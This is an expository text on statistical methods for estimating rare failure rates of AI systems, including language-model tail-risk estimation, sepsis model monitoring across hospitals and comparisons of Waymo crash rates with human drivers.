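The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city. If testers know how the mix of conditions differs, they can use a simpler method. Suppose rain accounts for 2% of 30,000 failure-free trials but 20% of use. If the system fails only in rain, its failure rate in use will be ten times its rate in the test, so the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In general, testers multiply the bound by the largest ratio between a condition's share of use and its share of the test. If a condition never occurs in the test, the test gives no useful bound on failures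 in that condition.

### Whether to rely on prior belief

One objection to the 69-million-mile result is that most of the confidence was there before the test. An assessor who was 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver was already at least 90% sure that it was as safe as one, and the driving raises this only to 95%. An assessor who started at 10% would reach only 19% after the same miles. Zhao and colleagues could fairly reply that their method makes this dependence on prior confidence visible, whereas choosing a full prior for mathematical convenience can hide it.

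Justifying 90% confidence is harder. The developer's record is one possible source of evidence. If an assessor starts with no view of a development method, and all *n* earlier products made with it met the required standard, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will meet it at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes out of eight. The assessor also has to know that all eight products met the standard, which raises the original problem for each of them. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of a system, which may differ from the real system and its surroundings.

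Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a simple safety system that monitors the car and can stop it. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods because it needn't use machine learning. This approach is sensible for some dangers, though the monitor has to detect them in time. An equivalent for a chatbot that gives medical advice is harder to imagine, since recognising a dangerous answer may take as much knowledge as giving a good one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still need to work out how to justify beliefs strong enough for driverless cars.

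The worst prior can also seem absurd because it requires the assessor to become less confident in the dose checker after 30,000 clean trials, when most people would conclude that it was probably better than its goal. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reply that the assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints, and the worst prior is only the most cautious interpretation of them. As the assessor adds more detailed beliefs, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis. An assessor who finds the result too pessimistic can therefore add another belief, provided they can defend it.

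The most conservative prior for one claim may be too optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues took the prior that gives the highest expected fatality rate and used it to calculate confidence that the rate is below a limit, and the result was generally too high. Assessors therefore have to find the most conservative prior separately for each claim, such as a limit on the failure rate or the chance of a year without failures.

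A regulator could ask for the calculation at several levels of prior confidence, including 50%, and require evidence for whichever level the safety case depends on. If a car passes at 90% but not at 50%, the regulator should examine the evidence for 90% prior confidence at least as closely as the driving record.

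## Estimating failure probabilities too small to observe directly

A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate but no estimate of it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the true rate could still be anything up to about 1 in 930. If developers retrain such a model and again see no failures, they can't tell whether the training helped.

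Plain sampling can estimate a rare failure rate, but at a high price. If the true rate is *e* and testers run *n* independent trials, the relative standard error (the standard error divided by *e*) is about

1 ÷ √(*n* × *e*)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. The expected number of failures is the number of trials times the failure rate, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires 10 million trials. A rate of one in a billion requires about 100 billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

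### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids most of this cost by sampling from a distribution in which failures are commoner, then reweighting them to recover their true probability. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model produces output *y*, and let *f*(*y*) be 1 if that output is a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate is

*e* = the sum, over all outputs *y*, of *p*(*y*) × *f*(*y*)

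Now take an altered distribution that produces *y* with probability *q*(*y*). Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*y*) changes nothing:

*e* = the sum, over all outputs *y*, of *q*(*y*) × [*p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*)] × *f*(*y*)

This is the average of [*p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*)] × *f*(*y*) over outputs drawn from the altered distribution. Testers therefore draw *N* outputs from it, weight each failure by *p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*), and divide the sum of the weights by *N*. This works like reweighting an enriched test set, except that each output has its own weight. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered distribution can produce every failure the model can.

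In a hypothetical example, the model fails on 10% of samples from the altered distribution, and every failure is 10,000 times as likely under that distribution as under the real one, so each has a weight of 1/10,000. Testers draw 1,000 samples and find about 100 failures. The estimated failure probability is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need 10,000 times as many trials for the same relative error.

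The equal weights matter as much as the extra failures. In general,

relative standard error = √[(1 − *r* + *v*) ÷ (*N* × *r*)]

where *r* is the failure rate under the altered distribution and *v* is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. With equal weights, *v* is zero. If *v* were 3, the relative error in the example would double to about 20%.

Keeping the weights even is hard with a language model, because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the altered model makes each of 50 tokens just 10% less likely than the original does, the output's weight is (1 ÷ 0.9)⁵⁰, or about 194.

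### When the altered distribution misses some ways of failing

Suppose the model in the invented case gives medical advice and can fail in two ways. It states a wrong dose in one of every million outputs and names a wrong drug in nine of every million, so the total failure rate is again 1 in 100,000. The altered distribution raises the rate of wrong doses to 10% of outputs but lowers the rate of wrong drugs to one in a million.

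In 999 of every 1,000 tests with 1,000 samples each, no wrong drug appears. The testers see about 100 wrong doses, each with a weight of 1/100,000, and estimate the failure rate at one in a million. This is a tenth of the true rate of one in 100,000, yet the relative error calculated from those samples is only 10%. In the remaining test, one wrong drug appears with a weight of 9 and raises the estimate to about 0.9%, roughly 900 times the true rate. The average over all the tests is exactly right, but any single test gives an estimate far from the true rate.

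A common diagnostic is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

For 100 failures with equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. When the wrong drug turns up, its weight dominates the others and the effective sample size drops to about 1, which shows that the estimate is useless. But in the 999 tests that miss the wrong drugs, it stays at 100, so the estimate looks reliable. Yang and colleagues use this measure to tune their method and warn that the observed weights can't rule out that the sample missed other failures.

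Better checks look for failures that the altered distribution neglects. If testers have examples of failures from earlier use, they can compute *p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*) for each. A large value shows that *q* gives that failure too little probability, even if the failure never appeared in the sample. Testers can also repeat the estimate with a differently altered distribution. If the two results differ by much more than their stated errors, at least one distribution is neglecting some failures. Neither check can rule out a kind of failure that nobody has seen and both distributions neglect.

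### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure through a series of commoner events. It needs a score for how close each case came to failing, and a series of levels that ends in failure itself. Then

*e* = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the level before)

For a simulated driverless car, the score could be the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. In an invented example, the gap falls below 4 metres on one trip in ten, below 2 metres on a tenth of those trips, below 1 metre on a tenth of those, and below 30 centimetres on a tenth of those. The car hits the pedestrian on a tenth of the trips with a gap below 30 centimetres. Multiplying the five fractions gives a collision probability of 1 in 100,000 per trip.

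The testers start with 1,000 simulated trips and keep the 100 or so that reach the first level. They copy these until they have 1,000 again, then make random changes to each copy. They accept changes by a rule that keeps the trips in realistic proportions, and they reject any change that takes a trip back below the level. About a tenth of the new trips reach the second level, and the testers repeat the process from there. In adaptive versions, the testers set each level after seeing the scores, so that a chosen share of trips always reaches it.

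If the trips at each level were independent, each factor would have a relative error of about 9.5%, and the product of the five factors would have a relative error of about 21%. Reducing the product's error to 10% would take 4,500 trips per level, or 22,500 in total, compared with 10 million by plain sampling. Estimating a one-in-a-billion failure probability with the same 10% error would take nine levels and about 73,000 trips. Real tests need more trips because copies resemble the trips they came from and so are not independent.

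Splitting can also miss ways of failing. If most collisions come from a rare camera fault, the first 1,000 trips may include no such fault, and changing copies of ordinary near misses may never produce one. For many language-model failures, it is hard to find a score for how close a run came to failing. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. The deletion is easy to detect, but there is no obvious way to measure how close a run came to it.

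### One prompt or all the prompts in use

A model can produce different outputs from the same prompt, so each prompt has its own failure probability. The failure rate in use is the average of these probabilities, weighted by each prompt's share of use. For example, if a model fails once in a billion outputs on ordinary prompts, but 10% of the time on one prompt in a million, its failure rate in use is about one in ten million, and nearly all the failures come from the unusual prompts. Testers who took an ordinary prompt's failure probability for the rate in use would underestimate that rate by a factor of about 100, even if they had measured the probability perfectly.

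Some methods estimate the failure probability of a fixed prompt. Others assume that the model always gives its most likely output, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. Testers can't calculate the failure rate in use from either result unless they also know how often each kind of prompt occurs.

### Estimates for a fixed prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling on 313 harmful requests and five models with safety training. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each unaltered model and had an automated judge mark them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most likely tokens, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures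 were 0.3% and 17.9%.

The researchers then estimated the same probabilities from 1,000 answers drawn from altered models. Most estimates were close to the brute-force ones, and importance sampling generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. For flattery or invented facts in reply to harmless prompts, importance sampling also did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size.

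The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs turns up about once in the reference sample, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for one failure in 10,000 runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the reference sample contained no failures, so the comparison can't reveal cases where importance sampling reported a risk that was far too high. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too small to check with a sample of 10,000. The judge's false flags could also account for some of the small estimates.

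Yang and colleagues could check much smaller probabilities because they chose simpler events, such as whether a particular token appears in the output. For each ordinary output, they added up the probability that the model gave the target token at every step up to its first appearance. The average of these sums equals the true probability of the event, and every output contributes to it even if the token never appears. For the rarest events they report, the reference values computed this way had relative errors of about 1%.

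Their method improves the altered distribution over many rounds to make the event more common while keeping the weights even. They tested it on 319 events and two models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. With only 128 samples, the 95% range for tokens as rare as one in a billion was about a factor of 15 either way. That is too rough to compare two similar models but good enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

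These sample counts leave out the 38,400 outputs that the method used to find each altered distribution for the single-token events. With those outputs included, the median reduction in computing was still 5,670-fold for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million. For more common events, the method can increase the computing needed. To estimate how often GPT-2 produces three common words in a set order, which happens about once in 390 outputs, the method used a twelfth of the samples but about 59 times as much computing. It reduced total computing only for events rarer than a threshold somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000.

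The savings were also smaller for more complicated events. When three words could appear in any order, the largest saving in computation was 11-fold, probably because the altered distribution had to cover every order. Real failures can take many more forms, so their probabilities may be even harder to estimate.

Reichherzer and colleagues measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate back to where they are rare. They use a series of altered models, numbered by a setting *α*, in which failures become commoner as *α* rises. The original model is at *α* = 0. If the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line,

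ln(rate at 0) = ln(rate at *α*) − *α* × slope

They estimate the slope from the same failures they count, by averaging how quickly the log-probability of each failure changes with *α*. In one case, 124 of 1,024 outputs at *α* = 4.5 were failures (12.1%). With an invented slope of 1.8, the estimate for the original model would be 3.7 in 100,000. With a slope of 2.0, it would be 1.5 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot.

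The failures in this study were pieces of insecure code written by versions of one model, Qwen3-8B. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each estimate used one batch of 1,024 marked outputs, plus unmarked ones to choose *α*, while counting directly can take hundreds of thousands of outputs.

Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to each batch. This worked well for short expressions, where the failure took only one form. For longer functions, how well it worked depended on coverage, the share of failures in the direct count whose code also appeared among the failures in the altered batch. The table shows six of the 12 results for functions. A ratio of 1 would be a perfect estimate.

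| Coverage | Direct count, failures per 10,000 | Extrapolation ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 11 | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 39 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 72 | 1.21 | 0.94 |

The top two rows show both kinds of error from the invented drug example, with one estimate about 77 times too low and the other 11 times too high. In the top row, the 95% interval for importance sampling ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, so it gave no sign that the estimate was far too low. Extrapolation avoided the worst errors, but it was eight times too low in one case and five times too high in another. Testers can calculate coverage only after the direct count, so they can't use it to choose between the methods. The best use of the batch seems to be to run both methods and treat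 a large disagreement as a warning.

Testers can also sample from several altered distributions at once and combine the results. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, using a small model trained on children's stories. Among other things, they estimated how often the model writes text that is very hard to read. They compared their method with ordinary sampling of 4.2 million outputs, using about the same number of generated tokens for both. Their method estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could, and its intervals in the tails were much narrower relative to the estimates. But some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size when the sampling runs were doubled in length, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

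Their method needs a score, as splitting does, but it can work without access to a model's internals. Yang and colleagues tested it on their token events as a rival to their own method, though they gave it 1.38 times the computing budget. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no instances of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Estimates over random inputs

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. It uses three small models and 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It computes the reference values from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each of eight kinds of text. A one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in a sample of that size, so its reference value has a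 relative error of about 50%.

The method applies multilevel splitting to the values the model computes just before it chooses a token. It scores each sample by the target token's lead over its strongest competitor, and the event occurs when that lead is positive. Because the method samples these values from a fitted distribution instead of computing them from real inputs, a poor fit biases the estimate.

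Importance sampling over input text often found no input that produced the target token, and so estimated the token's probability as zero. A method called QLD, which recombines parts of the model's internal numbers from different inputs, never gave an estimate of zero, but its estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting gave estimates closer to the true probabilities on average, although its errors varied more from token to token.

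Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. One standard measure of error is

loss = truth ÷ estimate + ln(estimate ÷ truth) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which makes the average loss meaningless. Earlier researchers avoided this by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the user set the penalty for underestimates.

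When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on two of the models and tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Overestimating is usually the safer mistake when deciding whether to approve a model for high-stakes use. But a method that tends to overestimate doesn't provide an upper bound, because it may underestimate the probability of the next failure.

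### Extrapolating from the extremes of a smaller test

Some of the prompts that a model meets in use will probably be riskier than any that the testers tried. If *F*(*t*) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most *t*, then for *n* independent prompts

P(at least one prompt has a failure probability above *t*) = 1 − *F*(*t*)ⁿ

A test of 1,000 prompts contains almost no information about the riskiest prompt in 100,000. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, helps because the upper tails of many distributions have similar simple shapes. Testers can fit such a shape to their most extreme results and extend it to rarer ones.

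In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, 100 have a failure probability above 1 in 1,000,000, ten are above 1 in 100,000, and one is above 1 in 10,000. The number of prompts falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in failure probability. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 100,000 has a failure probability above 1%, far higher than any in the test, and a set of 100,000 prompts has about a 63% chance of containing at least one such prompt.

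In 2025, Jones and colleagues took this approach in their paper on forecasting rare language-model behaviours, using results from a small set of prompts to Claude models to forecast the worst risks among a much larger set. According to Angell and colleagues, sampling enough outputs to estimate each prompt's risk would have taken too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in. That could underestimate the risk of a prompt with many possible harmful answers.

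Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their own importance sampling estimates. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and found that rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. From a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases, they accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split would put paraphrases of nearly every request in both.

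Forecasts over a much wider range depend on the pattern continuing. In the invented test, the highest point on the line comes from a single prompt, and the line must eventually bend because no probability can exceed 100%. The forecast also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of those in use. If users later discover a new kind of prompt that reliably causes failures, the tail estimated from the earlier test does not account for it.

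### Why a search for failures gives no rate

Testers often search for failures, for example by having experts or another program rewrite prompts until the model does something wrong. Finding one such prompt shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens, because, as with a convenience set, nobody knows how likely the prompt was to occur in use.

Searches of two models might each take 100 attempts to find a prompt that produces a harmful answer. If one prompt is a question that patients ask every day and the other is a string of random characters that no patient would type, the models could have very different failure rates in use. A search that finds no failures doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate, because the 3 ÷ *n* rule applies only to prompts drawn at random from actual use.

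Importance sampling is also a way to find failures, but testers record how likely each one was under both the altered distribution and the real one. They need both probabilities to reweight what they find. A search without them can still provide a starting point, because the failures it finds may reveal gaps in an altered distribution. The model's probability of producing one particular harmful answer is also a lower bound on the failure probability for that prompt, though usually a tiny one.

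The failure rate over ordinary use can also be the wrong measure when someone is trying to make the model fail. An attacker chooses the prompt and can repeat it. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 outputs, someone who sends it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. For that threat, whether a search can find such a prompt, and how much effort that takes, matter more than how rarely ordinary users would send it.

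## Comparing test results with performance in use

Test results are predictions of how a model will perform in use. To check those predictions, someone has to keep counting failures once the model is in use. This is harder than in a test, because the mix of cases changes, people act on the model's output, and nobody checks most of its answers.

### One sepsis model at four health systems

In Epic's own tests at three sites, version 2 of its sepsis model had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86. Wong and colleagues studied the model in live use at four American health systems, across 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays between 2023 and 2025. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

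| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Median predictions per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

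Epic's AUC figures held up well. Thresholds are the bigger problem for a hospital that relies on results from elsewhere. The threshold of 25 used at Tufts would catch less than 60% of sepsis cases in Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee that alerts are right more often. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

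The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues' 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting those patients as missed would lower sensitivity from 60% to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. The difference between the two depends partly on how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood, which no test at another hospital could measure.

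Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on those they develop in hospital, which are harder to predict. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan. The method of counting may also explain part of the variation in AUC, since patients in Michigan received many more scores and those without sepsis therefore had more chances to reach a high one. It can't explain all of the variation, because the AUC still ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 when Wong and colleagues judged each prediction separately over the next four hours.

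Version 1 did worse everywhere. Its AUC in the same study ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. In an earlier external validation, at the University of Michigan in 2021, its AUC was 0.63. Wong and colleagues think it may have done poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor, which would let it score well by detecting that doctors already suspected an infection. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

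All four systems had tuned version 2 on their own past patients, so the study can't show how well it works without tuning. A hospital therefore needs its own test, but it needn't take long. Estimating a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 points takes roughly 370 sepsis cases, which MetroHealth sees in about 11 weeks.

### How alerts change the records

Once staff respond to alerts, the model affects the data that people use to judge it. For example, an alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the Sepsis-3 definition requires.

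Suppose an alert goes off for 100 patients, 20 of whom would have met the definition anyway. If it leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten others whose organs are failing for another reason, the records will show 30 cases, and the positive predictive value will rise from 20% to 30%. If early treatment instead prevents organ damage in five of the original 20, the records may show only 15 cases, and the positive predictive value will fall to 15% even though the alert did what the hospital wanted.

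Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after version 2 replaced version 1. This is some reassurance, but the two effects in the example could cancel out, and version 1 was already raising alerts when the earlier records were made. The comparison between versions may also favour version 2, because only version 2 was prompting doctors to act during the study.

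Running a model silently, as at Tufts, avoids these effects but can't show whether its alerts help patients. Wong and colleagues couldn't run the model silently because the hospitals already depended on the alerts. A hospital could instead withhold alerts for a small random share of patients and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. That is easier to justify when it is uncertain whether the alerts help. Doctors could also review a random sample of charts and decide who had sepsis without relying on who received antibiotics.

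### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Crash records for driverless cars have a similar problem, because companies report many more minor crashes than human drivers do. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to correct for this in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, while a person was driving, or without a real crash, along with two that lacked a usable description, which left 736. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known name. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79,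 together 22% of the 736.

Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars had covered about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Both rates exclude motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

That interval accounts only for chance variation. The result depends far more on which crashes are counted. Of the 64 crashes, 25 were rated "yes" and 39 "maybe". Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate if only the 25 were counted, and 83% higher if all 372 driverless Waymo crashes among the 736 were counted. The higher figure, however, would compare crashes as minor as a scraped bumper with human crashes serious enough for a police report.

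Teoh and colleagues consider their judgement conservative, partly because police involvement appears in the records of only 68% of the "yes" crashes and 42% of the "maybe" ones. But it also appears in the records of 16% of the 577 crashes they excluded. The total is about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Police may attend a minor crash because a driverless car is involved, so the higher total doesn't show that the judgement was wrong. If Waymo's count were too low by the same proportion, its rate would still be about 64% below the human one.

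The results also varied by city:

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is almost uninformative, because two crashes are consistent with any rate from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. In San Francisco, the interval runs from about 4% to 58% below the human rate. Some of the difference between cities comes from reporting rules. Arizona requires drivers to report crashes with more than $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human rate in Phoenix probably includes more minor crashes.

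The mileage figures affect the crash rate as much as the crash counts do. Between 2023 and 2024, crashes among human drivers in the San Francisco area fell by 4%, but the official mileage estimate rose by 29%, so the crash rate fell by a quarter. In Phoenix, crashes fell by 1% and estimated mileage fell by 18%, so the rate rose by 22%. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the states report mileage. They found that the mileage changes made little difference to their overall conclusion, but these could mislead anyone who tracks one city's crash rate from year to year.

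Crash rates are not available for other companies. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not how far their cars drive. Cruise, a former competitor, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, but it published no usable mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

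### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3, compared with an expected 58).

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers has a much higher injury crash rate than that of Teoh and colleagues, especially in San Francisco. Waymo expects human drivers there to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues counted about 1.3. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises its benchmark by about half and explains nearly all of the difference in Phoenix. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate would still be more than three times as high without this adjustment. The remaining difference is probably mainly geographic, because Waymo gives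 more weight to the dense areas where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding places.

Waymo's approach seems better for judging its cars on the streets they use, but it depends on more modelling. If the benchmark were the wider area, with the same allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco would be roughly 64%. Both analyses support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but the size of the advantage is much less certain than the published intervals suggest.

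Injury figures are also harder to interpret because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car. It adds that crashes in which an airbag inflates, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo, also fell by 82%.

A count designed for comparison can also leave out failures that a safety team needs to know about. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that entered a motorway by mistake in October 2025 and stopped in a lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's count excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers exclude them too. This makes the comparison fairer, but the company's engineers should still count such a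 crash as a failure.

The same article reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The article concludes that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of the 78, and that when Waymo did make a mistake, it was usually being too cautious.

### What the record shows about deaths

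Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the true rate could be as high as 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This is higher than the RAND study's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and excludes motorways.) Driverless cars with the same rate as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

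On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco was part of what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The crash was not Waymo's fault, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed him, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after an SUV hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the next lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo as of 28 August, none of them judged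 to be its fault.

If the San Francisco and Tempe crashes were the only fatal ones in the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, the measured rate is 0.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The 95% upper bound for two events is 6.30 ÷ 271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million, about the human rate. Waymo's record on deaths is therefore promising but not yet conclusive, and the company says it hasn't driven far enough to test fatal crashes separately.

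Leaving out crashes that weren't Waymo's fault would lower the bound to 1.1, but the human figure would then also have to leave out drivers who weren't at fault.

### Keeping a complete log

The missing mileage for Cruise shows why monitoring should start by recording how much a model is used. Without that figure, a log of complaints, crashes or alerts can't give a failure rate.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes what a good log contains. Its example is a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a driverless car's planned movement or to intervene. For each decision, the log should record the software version, the data the monitor received and the driving conditions. Engineers later work out what the right decision would have been. If the monitor braked and nothing happened,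 braking may not have been necessary, so they have to simulate what would have happened without braking.

The log should also record the kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many more failure-free decisions an assessor would need to regain 95% confidence after a single failure. In one scenario, the assessor would need about 10 trillion if they knew whether the failure was a missed hazard or a needless intervention, but about a thousandth as many if they knew only that a failure had occurred.

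The smaller figure is dangerously optimistic. Under the assessor's stated beliefs, a good monitor might almost never make one of the two kinds of mistake, so seeing that kind is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the log doesn't record the kind of mistake, the assessor can't use this evidence, but can calculate the confidence for each possibility and use the lowest. The exact figures depend on illustrative assumptions about extremely small failure rates, but recording the kind of mistake usually takes little effort compared with more testing.

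### Finding the failures nobody reports

Staff usually learn whether an alert was false, because they examine the patient. They may never learn that the model missed someone. Monitoring therefore needs a random sample of unflagged cases, and the estimate is

sensitivity = *T* ÷ (*T* + *U* × *m* ÷ *n*)

where *T* is the number of true alerts, *U* is the number of unflagged cases, *n* is the number of those that experts review and *m* is the number of missed cases they find.

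At Tufts, the model caught 650 sepsis cases and raised no alert in 27,469 stays. If doctors reviewed 1,000 of the stays without an alert and found sepsis in 15, they would estimate that the model missed about 412 cases in total. Its estimated sensitivity would be 61%, with an interval of about 49% to 72%. Reviewing more patients with scores just below the threshold would probably narrow the interval, as long as the doctors reweight the results to account for the uneven sampling.

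### Late results and repeated checks

Failures often take time to discover. Suppose a model fails on 50 of the 1,000 cases it handles each week, and staff discover 20 of those failures within one week, 40 within two and all 50 within three. A chart drawn today would show failure rates of 5%, 4% and 2% for the last three weeks, as if the model were improving. The simplest remedy is to report only on cases at least three weeks old. For an earlier warning, staff can estimate the latest week's total by dividing the 20 failures found so far by 40%, the share they normally discover in the first week, but this estimate will be wrong if the speed of discovery changes.

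Waymo's figures could have a similar delay. The company confirms serious injuries from police reports, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't obtain the report before publication.

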